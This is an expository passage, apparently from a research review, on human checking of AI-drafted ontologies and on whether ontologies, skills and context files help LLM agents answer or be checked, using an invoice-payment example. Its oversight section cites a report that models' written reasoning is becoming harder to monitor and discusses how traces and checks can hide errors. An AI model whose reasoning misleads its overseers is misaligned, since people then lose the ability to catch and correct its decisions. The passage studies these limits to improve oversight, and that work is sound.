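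These thresholds are rough because they depend on those six questions. They also hold only if people treat a verdict the same way however good the model is. In practice, people would probably trust a better model more and catch even fewer of its errors.

The invoice company also needs its purchasing manager to find errors that the model can't find, more than it needs high average accuracy. If the model that recommends verdicts shares the drafting model's idea of a contract, its verdicts will be wrong on exactly the lines where the manager's knowledge matters. Suppose the recommended verdict is wrong on all 200 errors in the earlier 1,000-line draft. If reviewers performed as the engineers did, they would let through 56 of those errors without the recommended verdicts and 112 with them.

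The OE-Assist task is also easier than the manager's in one respect, because the engineers judged only whether an ontology could answer a question, not whether the answer would be true. The company's draft can answer "Which invoices may we pay today?", but the answer would wrongly include the invoice from Harrow Cleaning. Lippolis and colleagues report that participants who didn't know a subject could judge an ontology's structure but not whether its meaning was correct.

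### Evidence from other kinds of checking

There is little else on this for ontologies, but people check machine-made data in many other fields.

The most encouraging result comes from systematic reviews in medicine, which combine the results of many studies. Somebody has to copy the details of each study into a table. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) compared having Claude extract the data and a person verify it with having people do all the work, in six reviews already under way. Across 9,341 items from 63 studies, the assisted method was 91.0% accurate and the human method 89.0%. Major error rates were similar, at 2.5% and 2.7%, and the assisted method saved a median of 41 minutes per study.

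This was real work by people with a professional interest in the result, and the judges comparing the two versions did not know which method had produced each. But the figures describe only the finished tables, so they don't show how many of Claude's errors the verifiers caught. The verifiers could also look up every item in a published article, while part of what the purchasing manager knows isn't written down. Missing items were the most common error in both methods. The study used Claude models up to 3.5 Sonnet. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), published in June before any results, is a plan for a similar comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 100 clinical trials.

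In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) measured which errors people catch. They showed 2,784 online workers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a value "according to the AI" for a particular year and category of emissions, and the workers had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had chosen the values themselves and modelled the errors on those of real language models.

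The workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of values from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the definitions, such as the rule that a figure must cover the whole company, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. Only 21% of workers accepted a correct value that they needed to know two ways of accounting for purchased electricity to recognise as correct.

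The framework agreement is most like the errors of definition. The purchasing manager knows the business better than these workers knew emissions accounting, so the 31% may be too pessimistic. That figure also comes from very few tables. Every worker saw a suggested value, so the experiment can't separate errors missed because of the suggestion from errors missed because the task was hard.

#### Does experience help?

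Experience seems to reduce automation bias but not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

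*AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, found a smaller advantage for experience. When an AI label was wrong, tutors were also wrong 66% of the time and online workers 75.5% of the time. Both groups did better without AI labels.

In the emissions study, workers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct values. A company that lets its keenest supporters of AI volunteer as reviewers may therefore catch fewer errors.

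#### When the review inflates the draft's score

Suggestions can also distort the figures used to judge a draft. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 410 online workers. Those who saw a model's labels were no faster than the others, but they felt more confident and their labels moved towards the model's. Scoring the model against these influenced labels raised its F1 by as much as 0.56 on some labels. The tasks were subjective, so the effect may be smaller where answers are clearer. Still, if experts who have read a draft also decide how much of it is right, its measured precision may be too high. A fairer test would compare the draft with answers from experts who hadn't seen it.

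### What might reduce over-acceptance

Reviewers don't reliably notice when they are checking too little. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent on programming tasks. When they missed defects that produced no visible failure, they were often still highly confident. Many had made only generic checks that couldn't have revealed the defect.

Warning reviewers doesn't solve the problem either. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) told 12 experts to "verify, don't copy" an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, but the experts caught only 44% of the planted errors.

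#### Judging before seeing the suggestion

Experts in the EduPanel study first scored 12 videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing, without seeing the AI system's ratings. They then saw its scores and reasons, said how far they agreed, and could change their own scores. They kept most of their scores whether or not the system was right, changing 17% where it was right and 21% where the researchers had planted an error. Their average error on a five-point scale fell from 0.87 to 0.73, though some of this may be due to practice, since no group scored the videos twice without AI.

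No group saw the AI's scores first, so the study can't show that the order protected the experts. *Trusting the Tool* cites earlier research in which asking people to decide before seeing an AI recommendation did reduce over-reliance. Some projects already work this way. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes an annotation project that revealed a model's labels only after the annotators had made their own judgements.

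With this order, the model can still help catch what reviewers miss. In the WhoSaidIt project, the model identified an inference that annotators had missed, that someone who says a dish doesn't look vegetarian may well be a vegetarian. In the EduPanel study, all 12 experts initially accepted a biology video that placed DNA copying in the wrong phase of cell division, and the AI system flagged the mistake.

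A company can easily hide a recommended verdict until the reviewer has answered. To hide the draft as well, it has to turn each line into an open question. The purchasing manager would answer "Which documents authorise a payment?" or sort a list of document types into groups, instead of approving "Every framework agreement is a contract". Software could then compare the answers with the draft.

The extra time depends on how often the manager's answer differs from the draft. At a minute per line, 1,000 lines take about 17 hours. If the two differ on 250 lines, spending a second minute on each adds about four hours. Open questions will probably take longer than a minute each, so it makes sense to use them first for the rules that release money.

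#### Showing sources in place of verdicts

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested what reviewers should see beside a machine's answer. In the study, 162 members of the public reviewed details that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as the location of a study or its main finding. About 30% of the details were plausible but wrong. One group could open the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that a search program ranked as most relevant to the answer. The last group saw a language model's explanation of why the answer was right or, for some wrong answers, why it was wrong.

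Irons and colleagues report the average time, accuracy and acceptance rate for each group. Since they also give the share of wrong answers, it is possible to work out approximate catch rates and false-alarm rates:

| Shown beside the answer | Seconds per answer | Accuracy | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 85.7% | 74% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33 | 83.1% | 81% | 16% |
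| Model's explanation | 25 | 80.8% | 41% | 2% |

The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy and were equally confident. But people who read the model's explanations missed more than half of the errors. They also rejected almost nothing that was right, which offset the missed errors in overall accuracy, so a company that measured only accuracy would barely notice the difference between the groups.

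At these rates, checking a 1,000-line draft with 200 errors would take about nine hours with passages and seven with explanations. Reviewers using passages would catch about 80 more errors, but they would also raise more than 100 extra false alarms, which somebody would have to sort out. For answers that summarised or combined several facts, people did best with the full article.

In other experiments too, sources were safer than explanations. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people who received a wrong answer did best when it came with sources but no explanation. In *AI Knows Best?*, written reasoning from the AI increased over-reliance, while highlighting the relevant text had no notable effect.

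Reviewers also have to open the sources. Irons and colleagues excluded participants who mostly didn't, so their results describe only people who did. Skipping the sources may not be a serious problem, at least in experiments. In a fact-checking study reported in the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 64% of participants opened both evidence passages for every claim.

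However, sources help only when they contain the truth. The articles about animals contradicted the wrong answers, or at least did not support them. But according to the invoice company's files, a framework agreement is a contract, so a relevant passage would make the purchasing manager more likely to approve the error. When a rule is unwritten, asking the reviewer an open question or showing them an example of a payment the agent would make is more likely to help.

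#### Planting known errors

The catch rate in a test with planted errors depends heavily on which errors the employer plants. The experts in the EduPanel study caught 29% of planted scores that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. In the emissions study, the estimated catch rate would have been 82% if the test had used swapped digits and 31% if it had used errors of definition. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that planted errors measure detection only of the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. To plant an error like the one involving the framework agreement, a company needs an insider who already knows where the company's language differs from ordinary usage.

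It is less clear whether planted errors make reviewers more careful. Beck and colleagues showed half of their workers three wrong values at the start and the other half three correct ones, and this made no meaningful difference to how many later errors they caught. The workers who saw the wrong values didn't learn that they were wrong, though, and feedback might have had more effect.

A reviewer needs about 50 minutes to check fifty planted errors at a minute each, and a colleague needs perhaps two or three hours to write them and remove them afterwards. This gives only a rough estimate of how many such errors reviewers catch. If they catch 22 of the 50, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 58%.

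#### Requiring reasons

Requiring reviewers to explain rejections but not approvals can lead them to miss more errors. The nearest evidence is again from the emissions study, where half of the workers had to enter the right value whenever they marked one as incorrect. They flagged fewer values and missed more errors than the workers who only had to click "incorrect". They also rejected fewer correct values, so their overall accuracy did not suffer. The invoice company would still be worse off, because missed errors cost it more than false alarms.

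Requiring a reason for approval as well would remove this imbalance, but at 20 seconds per reason, it would add more than five hours to a review of 1,000 lines, and reviewers might soon paste the same sentence into every box. Pressure alone is no substitute for requiring reasons. A bonus for the most accurate workers made no meaningful difference in the emissions study, and in *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more at stake took longer to decide but tended to follow wrong AI advice more often.

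Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the items and another correct those the first group flags. The purchasing manager could then reject the line about framework agreements with one click, and a knowledge engineer would ask what was wrong with it and write the new axiom.

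## What a knowledge structure does for an agent's answers

Suppose the purchasing manager has reviewed and approved the ontology, including the line "Every framework agreement is a contract". The company can now use the ontology in two ways, separately or together. Software can put the relevant part in the invoice agent's prompt as context before the agent decides. Software can also compare the agent's answer with the ontology afterwards as a check.

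### Before and after the answer

When an ontology is used as context, the agent receives it as ordinary text. For example, when an invoice arrives from Harrow Cleaning, software selects the concepts and rules about invoices, contracts and payments, writes them as sentences or short lists, and adds them to the prompt, up to a length limit. The agent then looks up specific facts in the knowledge graph, such as whether contract 417 is in force, and decides whether to pay. The agent usually follows the text it was given, but it isn't forced to.

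The earlier checks work on the draft ontology, but another check works on the finished answer. Someone might ask the agent when the contract with Harrow Cleaning expires. The agent writes a query, a formal request to the knowledge graph, but mistakenly requests the supplier's expiry date. In the ontology, only contracts have expiry dates, and no supplier is a contract, so a program can flag the query without knowing the right date. The agent then gets a message and a second attempt, called a retry.

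Correct answers can also trigger a flag, and wrong ones can pass:

| Question | What the agent looks up | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does the contract expire? | The supplier's expiry date | Flags it, because suppliers aren't contracts | Caught error |
| What discount does the contract give? | The contract's discount | Flags it, because nobody added "has discount" to the ontology | False alarm |
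| Who approved the contract? | The person who signed it for the supplier | Passes it, because a person can sign a contract | Missed error |

A retry may repair a caught error, but after a false alarm it may replace a right answer with a wrong one.

### When experts approve a wrong axiom

With the line about framework agreements in its prompt, the agent will probably pay every invoice that cites one, even if nobody ordered the work. Without the ontology, it might have paid some of these invoices and held others, depending on their wording. If 40 such invoices arrive in a year and the agent would have paid 15 without the ontology, it may now pay all 40 for the same approved reason. An accountant who compares two similar invoices will no longer find that the agent treated them differently.

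When a program uses the ontology to check the agent's decisions, the same line can overturn a correct one. Suppose the company wants to avoid late fees, so the program flags any unpaid invoice that meets the ontology's conditions for payment. The agent finds no order for the cleaning and rightly withholds payment. But the ontology lists agreement 12 as a contract in force, so the program flags the invoice, and the agent pays it on the retry.

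*AutoOntologyBench* includes an experiment on how much one wrong element in a set of rules harms a model's answers. The benchmark has 19,947 tasks that software can grade, in fields from chemistry to access policies. For 2,400 of them, the researchers gave nine models a correct set of rules, a copy with one error, and a copy with the error repaired. In the 1,500 tasks whose solution depended on the faulty element, the success rate fell from 79.1% with the correct rules to 55.5% with the error, then rose to 73.4% after the repair. In the other 900, the error changed the success rate by only 0.6 percentage points.

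This makes such errors easy to overlook in an average. If one invoice in fifty cites a framework agreement, a test on 100 invoices will contain about two, and the agent could fail both and still score 98%. The models also solved more than half of the dependent tasks with the error in place, so an agent doesn't always act on what the structure contains. (Whether a particular decision rests on the line that its trace cites needs a separate test.)

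### Seven models and a protein database

*What Does an Ontology Catch?* (Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek, October 2026) is the most careful study of ontologies as checks. Seven models each answered 210 questions three times, giving 4,410 answers. The questions were about UniProt, a public protein database with its own ontology. Of these, 70 were simple lookups and 140 required the agent to combine, filter or count facts. The researchers generated every question together with a correct query, so they knew the right answer to each.

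They compared ontologies from three kinds of source:

- The curated ontology is the one UniProt's makers publish, and the researchers used it unchanged.
- The data-derived ontology is an automatic summary of which kinds of things the database actually links by which relations. It includes only patterns that occur at least five times.
- Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the model-written ontologies from the same summary and a sample of entries. It wrote three this way, and three more from a summary with masked names, to make it harder for the model to rely on its memory of the published ontology.

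A program turned each ontology into checks in the same way and applied them to the 3,383 answers that contained a checkable query:

| Source of the check | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Curated ontology | 18.9% | 16.8% |
| Data-derived ontology | 8.2% | 3.5% |
| Model-written, first draft | 6.7% | 3.2% |
| Model-written, second draft | 8.6% | 6.6% |
| Model-written, third draft | 43.4% | 24.3% |
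| Model-written, masked names | 5.0% | 1.8% |
| No ontology, flag only empty results | 2.5% | 0.1% |

About 15.5% of the checked answers were wrong, so random flags would be right about that often. The curated ontology flagged roughly 100 wrong answers and 480 correct ones. Its flags were right 17.1% of the time, and the difference from random flagging could easily be due to chance. The data-derived ontology's flags were right 29.9% of the time, but it missed more than nine out of ten wrong answers.

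The same model wrote all three unmasked drafts from the same material, yet the third flagged about four times as many correct answers as the second. A company that asks for only one draft can't tell how often that draft will flag correct answers unless it tests it on answers it knows are correct.

Orzechowski and colleagues also planted errors in correct queries, and had registered their main comparisons on these in advance. The checks did much better on the planted errors. The curated ontology caught 60% of them, though its false-alarm rate was still 15%. But retrying whenever a query returned nothing caught 79%, with no false alarms. Most of the planted errors produced an empty result, while nearly all of the models' own errors produced a plausible one. Developers who test a check only on planted errors could therefore badly overestimate how well it works.

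#### Why correct answers triggered flags

Two annotators examined 32 of the false alarms that the curated ontologies produced on four public graphs, and agreed on the cause of 28. In 17 cases, the query used a term that the data contained but the ontology did not declare. For example, the ontology of Rhea, a database of chemical reactions, leaves out four relations that each appear between 15,032 and 90,295 times in the data, so every correct query that uses one of them is flagged.

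The other 11 came from a closed-world reading, which treats anything unrecorded as false rather than unknown. Suppose that, under the invoice company's ontology, anything that authorises a payment is a contract, and the graph records that order 88 authorised a payment. Software using the normal reading of an ontology infers that order 88 is a contract, while software using the closed-world reading reports a violation because nobody recorded it as one. People who write ontologies usually intend the normal reading, but a check needs the closed-world reading because it would otherwise find almost nothing to flag.

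Agents face the same ambiguity when they query a graph. Payne, Tamma and Daga (2026) point out in *Discoverable Agent Knowledge* that the current standards for describing knowledge graphs don't cover how to interpret an empty result. If the invoice agent finds no order for the cleaning, either nobody ordered it or somebody ordered it by phone and never recorded the order. The company has to state which the agent should assume.

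The researchers also switched on the curated ontology's rules one type at a time. Rules about which things belong to which class flagged only 0.6% of correct answers, but also only 3.1% of wrong ones. Adding domain and range rules raised the rates to 8.8% and 8.0%, so the combined rules flagged correct answers about as often as wrong ones. The remaining flags came from requiring every term to be declared.

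Fixing a mismatch between an ontology and its data can make the ontology's checks flag more correct answers. In a private graph of nearly a billion triples, 94.2% of the triples used names that were not in the ontology, and the checks flagged between 56% and 73% of correct answers, depending on the model. After an expert spent three hours matching 115 terms to the data, the checks flagged between 70% and 85% of correct answers, presumably because more of the ontology's rules now applied.

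#### Why changes of meaning got through

The planted errors included 245 that changed a query's meaning but not its form, for instance by requesting the smallest value instead of the largest. The curated ontology, the data-derived one and the masked model-written ones caught none of them.

This is because these checks compare the query only with the ontology, not with the question. A query for the company's smallest invoice is as well formed as one for its largest, so no rule about invoices can show that the agent chose the wrong query. One of the unmasked model-written ontologies did catch 25.7% of the changes, but it also wrongly flagged more correct queries than any other.

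Real errors were similar. The annotators looked at 64 wrong answers that had passed every check and agreed on the kind of error in 41. In 21 cases the agent had followed the wrong links through the graph, and in 13 it had used the wrong filter or scope. Similar errors at the invoice company would be naming the supplier's signatory as the person who approved the contract, or including last year's invoices in this year's total. A better ontology would hardly have helped, because almost none of these errors broke a rule that an ontology could contain.

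#### A language model as judge

A language model can read the question as well as the query. In the comparison, each agent's own model judged the answer using the question, the query and the results. It caught 40.3% of wrong answers, about twice as many as the curated ontology, and flagged 16.2% of correct ones, a similar rate to the ontology's. In a separate test, a judge caught all 41 planted changes of meaning.

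The order reversed when the agents acted on the flags:

| Source of the flags | Wrong answers fixed | Correct answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Curated ontology | 28 | 5 |
| Data-derived ontology | 3 | 1 |
| Language model as judge | 40 | 83 |

Retries prompted by the judge did more harm than good, even though its flags were right more often. This is probably because the judge gave a reason in plain language and the agent deferred to it, much as human reviewers defer to a confident suggestion. A flag for an undeclared term gives an agent less reason to abandon a right answer. An invoice company might do better to have a person check the judge's flags. Nearly one in three would be a real error, enough to justify the time.

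The curated ontology's retries produced a net gain of 23 answers from nearly 580 flags, or about one for every 25 retries. The median retry used about 66,000 tokens (the word fragments providers charge for) and took 46 seconds. Telling the agent which rule it had broken had no detectable advantage over just asking it to check again. Combining the curated and data-derived checks caught only three more wrong answers than the curated check alone and added 28 false alarms.

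How much a knowledge structure helps depends on how often the agent is wrong. Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered only 11.8% of 170 human-written UniProt questions correctly. The curated ontology caught 34.3% of its errors, and the ontology's flags were correct significantly more often than random flags.

#### Context helped the weaker models

Orzechowski and colleagues also put the ontologies in the agents' prompts. Without an ontology, the seven models averaged 64.9% on UniProt. The curated ontology raised the average to 70.0% and the data-derived one to 72.1%. The difference between the two ontologies was statistically significant on UniProt but did not recur on Rhea.

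Much of the gain came from one model. Gemma-4-31B rose from 15.7% to 44.4% with the curated ontology and 52.7% with the data-derived one, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 stayed between 95% and 96% throughout. A list of permitted relations can do little to improve a model's queries when they are already nearly perfect. Such a model could still need a fact it can't find in the data, such as what the company means by "framework agreement", but the UniProt questions didn't test for that.

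Using the same ontology in the prompt and the check weakened the check. The curated ontology's catch rate was about 14 points lower when it was also in the prompt than when the data-derived ontology was. This is probably because an agent that has read the rules tends to avoid breaking them, so the remaining errors are mostly ones the rules allow. If the ontology itself is wrong, an agent that follows it will make errors that the check can't catch.

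#### What the comparison leaves open

Experts didn't correct a model's draft in any part of the study, so it can't show what expert review adds. Specialists wrote the curated ontologies to describe and share data, not to serve as checks, and the researchers used the files as published. The results do show that an ontology written by specialists isn't automatically a good check.

In the missing test, experts would correct one of Claude's drafts, and researchers would compare the catch and false-alarm rates before and after the correction. A company can measure the false-alarm rate itself by applying the ontology to a few hundred past payments that it knows were correct. Every flag is then a false alarm, and the reason for it shows whether the ontology lacks a term, treats missing data too strictly or contains a mistake. To find incorrect lines that permit too much, the company would also need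 past payments that it should have refused.

### When an ontology beats other ways of storing knowledge

The checks above tested finished answers on one database. The main experiment in *AutoOntologyBench* uses all 19,947 tasks to compare ways of preparing an agent. In most versions, the agent first studied the available evidence and took notes. It then used its notes to solve the task, and a program graded the result.

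| What the agent had | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 36.0% |
| Passages found by a search program | 38.7% |
| Rules in the source's own formal language | 39.0% |
| An ontology that the agent built | 41.9% |
| Passages, organised into an ontology | 44.8% |
| The experts' own rules | 57.8% |

These are averages over nine models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT6-sol. Organising the passages into an ontology added 6.1 points over search alone, or 4.1 if each source of tasks counts equally. The advantage of an ontology without search over search alone was less certain. It was 3.2 points, but equal weighting reduced it to 1.4, which could be chance. Each success also took about a fifth more tokens with the ontology.

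The benefit depended heavily on the field and was largest in chemistry (11.9 points) and biology (7.1 points). Many of those tasks combine databases that use different identifiers for the same thing, and no single passage shows which identifiers match. The ontology made results slightly worse in household tasks, access policies and web services. When a rule already existed in an executable formal language, as in the policies and web services, agents did best by writing in that language.

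The invoice company has both kinds of problem. An ontology could help the agent recognise that "Harrow Cleaning" in the contracts database and supplier 3318 in the accounts are the same firm. But the rule that no payment goes out without an order might work better as a few lines of code in the payment system, where the agent can't overlook or reinterpret it.

On the policy tasks, an agent could reach its goal but break a rule on the way. Agents with search alone solved 54.2% of these tasks, and agents with search and an ontology solved 53.7%. When only successes without a violation count, the agents with an ontology did better, at 51.7% compared with 50.2%, because they broke fewer rules. Rules in the source's own language still gave the best result, at 53.5%.

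Much of the 13-point gap between the agents' best result and the experts' rules may reflect the value of expertise. But the answer key was derived from those same rules, so their 57.8% is a ceiling that ordinary expert corrections would be unlikely to reach. The agents' ontologies were also very small, with a median of three concepts in a sample of 200. Each served a single task, and no person reviewed any of them. A company ontology has to serve for years and for questions nobody has thought of yet, which makes it harder to get right but spreads the work of reviewing it over many decisions.

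### When added ontology made answers worse

*Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026), first published in April, reports a study closer to ordinary business. It covers 50 tasks from five industries: financial technology, insurance, healthcare, Vietnamese banking, and Vietnamese insurance. Three models did every task three times under each of four conditions, for a total of 1,800 runs. The agent had no context, eight paragraphs of text about the industry, an ontology, or the same ontology plus a model that rated the finished answer.

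The ontology in this study described roles and workflows as well as concepts. For instance, it specified which figures a product manager should focus on and who must approve a handover. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 1. These are some of the results for Claude Sonnet 4:

| Task | No context | Text | Ontology | Ontology and rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handover in "buy now, pay later" lending | 0.27 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
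| Levels of a card security standard (PCI-DSS) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.89 |
| Meaning of an insurer's "combined ratio" | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Average over the five industries | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

The ontology clearly beat having no context, but plain text did at least as well as the ontology. Text and the ontology did not differ significantly on any of the four qualities the study scored with this model. With one of the other two models, the ontology was significantly better at keeping the agent in its role.

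Tuan and Sanyal suggest that an ontology helps most where the model has the least prior knowledge. The average gain over no context was 0.29 in Vietnamese banking and 0.28 in Vietnamese insurance, compared with 0.12 in the three English-language industries. The models' training data probably included a great deal about card security and combined ratios, and Tuan and Sanyal attribute the falling scores to the added material displacing what the models had already learned. They recommend leaving well-known concepts out of the prompt.

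The card security result is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The rating in the last condition did not change the answers, so both ontology columns show the same treatment. Yet three runs averaged 0.42 in one column and 0.89 in the other, a large difference to arise by chance. The drop for "combined ratio" is more convincing because it appears in both columns.

Claude Sonnet 4 judged all the answers, including its own, and no human experts checked its verdicts. The correct answers also came from the same ontology that the agents received, so the study measures how well an answer matches the ontology, not whether it is true. If the invoice company tested its agent this way, paying on a framework agreement would be scored as correct. Oddly, agents that received the ontology scored worse against an answer key taken from it, which may be partly due to the judge.

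The first author developed the platform that the study evaluates. The paper proposes checking answers against the ontology too, but the platform didn't do so yet. The text paragraphs came from the same source as the ontology, so they were tidier than a company's files would be, which may have made plain text perform better than it would in practice.

### Human-written and machine-written instructions

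Agents also consult readable structures other than ontologies. Many use "skills", which are folders of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent opens when a task seems to need them. A skill on paying invoices might list the steps and include a warning about framework agreements. Researchers have directly compared human-written and machine-written skills, but hardly anyone has done the same for ontologies.

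The largest comparison is by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*. On 87 tasks, skills that people had selected and written raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, across 18 combinations of model and agent software. For three of these combinations, the researchers also had the agent's model write skills, which a fresh copy of the agent then used:

| Agent | No skills | Machine-written | Human-written |
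|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Agents did worse with the machine-written skills than with no skills. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini runs that the researchers examined, the agent never opened the skills. In some Claude runs, the agent used up its time for the task writing the skill, so bad content was not the main reason for the worse results.

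One case does resemble the framework agreement. A machine-written skill for measuring a scanned object stated that the measurements were in millimetres. The agents followed it without question and gave a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The human-written skill warned against this assumption. However, the benchmark's grading later changed to accept the millimetre reading as well, so the task was probably ambiguous.

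Skills of moderate length added 21.5 points, while the longest added 0.7, though only five tasks had skills that long. Skills also helped more in natural science (28.8 points) than in software engineering (11.6), which fits Tuan and Sanyal's idea that written knowledge helps most where the model has the least knowledge of its own.

Machines can write better skills if they can test them. In *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an agent wrote a skill, watched another agent use it, worked out why attempts failed and revised it, producing up to four new versions per skill. A separate reviewing agent had to accept each version. On 83 SkillsBench tasks, the resulting skills scored 60.7%, against 56.4% for human-written skills and 54.5% for SkillEvolver, an earlier method in which an agent writes and revises a skill over two rounds. The human-written skills had not gone through the same testing,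 so the comparison with them is partly between tested and untested instructions.

This result, from October, weakens any general claim that people write better guidance than machines, but it depends on having an automatic test of success. The invoice company can test automatically whether a payment went through, but not whether it should have, unless somebody who knows the purchasing department has labelled the test cases. The machine then writes the guidance using tests that contain that person's knowledge.

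In programming, written guidance has had little effect on whether agents succeed. Many software projects contain a file of instructions for coding agents, often named AGENTS.md. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects. On average, developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% and machine-written files lowered it by 2%. Neither change was statistically significant, but developers' files did significantly better than machine-written ones. Both kinds raised costs, the machine-written files by more than 20%.

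The developers' files may be the closest thing in these studies to validated drafts, though Gloaguen and colleagues could establish only that people had probably written or edited them. They found that agents followed the instructions well but rarely solved more tasks as a result. They advise developers to write down only what the agent can't find elsewhere, such as unusual conventions.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found that context files had no measurable effect on success in 288 runs with Claude Code and Codex, though the study could only rule out effects larger than about 10 to 15 points. The agents failed because they designed or connected the code badly, not because they lacked knowledge about the project. Paying an invoice, by contrast, takes an agent little skill. The hard part is knowing that this company needs a separate order, and a short human-written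 line can supply that fact.

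## When a readable structure helps people oversee an agent

A knowledge structure that adds little to an agent's accuracy may still help the people responsible for the agent. They need to know what it is likely to do, stop it when it is wrong, and settle disputes about what it did.

### The argument for inspection

At the invoice company, the purchasing manager can read the line "Every framework agreement is a contract" before the agent pays anyone. Correcting that line should change how the agent treats every later invoice, whereas overruling a payment changes only that payment. A supplier whose invoice the agent refuses can contest a specific statement, such as that no order exists, by producing the order, without needing to know how a language model works.

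McGee and colleagues call for justified decisions instead of later explanations, with evidence and reasoning that should be accessible to both experts and non-specialists. If the agent explains a payment to Harrow Cleaning after making it, the explanation is new text that fits a decision already made, and nobody has approved it. A justification would consist of lines that existed before the invoice arrived and that a named person had accepted.

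*Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages* (2026) answers the objection that AI-written rules don't come from genuine expert reasoning by speculating that human experts also often invent reasons after deciding. On this view, the output should be judged by whether people can verify it. Software checks whether each clinical rule satisfies fixed constraints, whoever wrote it. Similarly, a person can check whether a payment follows from the company's approved lines without knowing what happened inside the model.

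A model's written reasoning is becoming a weaker guide to its behaviour, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report by the UK's AI Security Institute on its tests.

A readable structure helps people oversee an agent only if the structure is correct, it covers whatever decides the case, the reader understands it, and the agent's decision depends on it.

### Wrong lines and missing lines

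A readable structure can make oversight worse, because an approved error such as the one about framework agreements makes a bad payment look justified. Some errors do more damage than others. In *NoisyCausal* (2026), researchers put between one and four errors into a graph of causes and effects that a model used to answer questions. The answers stayed fairly accurate when a few links were missing. False links did more harm, and reversed links did the most. A reviewer with little time might therefore check the direction of each link first. But the invoice company's missing rule about separate orders is also harmful, because no other line in the ontology serves the same purpose.

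A structure can also be correct and still omit the factor that decided a case. Tuan and Sanyal list this among the weaknesses of their system. Suppose an invoice is marked "final demand", so the agent pays it a month early. The ontology doesn't include urgency, so the trace cites only contract 417 and the rule about contracts in force. Both are true and relevant, but neither explains why the agent paid this invoice before the others.

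*Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2026) offers a way to label answers by their source. An answer is "structured" if it comes entirely from running a query on the knowledge graph, and "parametric" if it comes from the model's memory. It is "synthesis" if the graph supplies some candidates and the model picks one using its own knowledge. Synthesis answers are probably the most misleading for an overseer, because their trace is genuine but incomplete.

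Forbidding the agent to use its own knowledge would solve this, but it can make the answers less accurate. In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, Canedo (2026) gave six models 125 questions, each with 50 facts from Wikidata, a large public knowledge graph. The models had to answer from those facts alone. Canedo scored the answers from 0 to 1 by how well their words matched the correct ones. The models averaged 0.710 on a set of 82 questions, where the facts contained the answer to 76, and 0.270 on a set of 43, where the facts contained the answer to only 16. When they answered the second set from memory, without any facts, they scored 0.427. The comparison is rough because the prompts also asked for different answer formats, but it suggests that when a structure is incomplete, people have to choose between accuracy and traceability.

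### What readers notice

People can understand how a model works and still miss its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 online participants estimated apartment prices with help from a model. The model added up fixed amounts, such as $350,000 for each bathroom. Some participants saw these amounts, while others saw only the predicted price.

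People who saw a formula with just two features were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so to that extent a readable model helped people anticipate its behaviour. But the formula badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, and people who could see how it worked stayed closer to the wrong price than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

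Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. Their later experiments fit this explanation. When participants estimated every price before seeing the model, those who could see its formula no longer did worse. A warning about the unusual combination of rooms also removed the difference.

The participants were members of the public, and the study used only a few unusual apartments to test whether they noticed mistakes. Still, an accountant reading a tidy trace showing that a contract is in force could easily make the same kind of error and forget to ask whether anyone ordered the work.

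The visible formula also helped the researchers design the unusual apartments, because they could read it and see that it would overvalue bathrooms. They were looking for a weakness in the formula rather than reviewing a particular decision. This may be the best use of a readable structure, and it favours inspecting the ontology in advance over reading traces one at a time.

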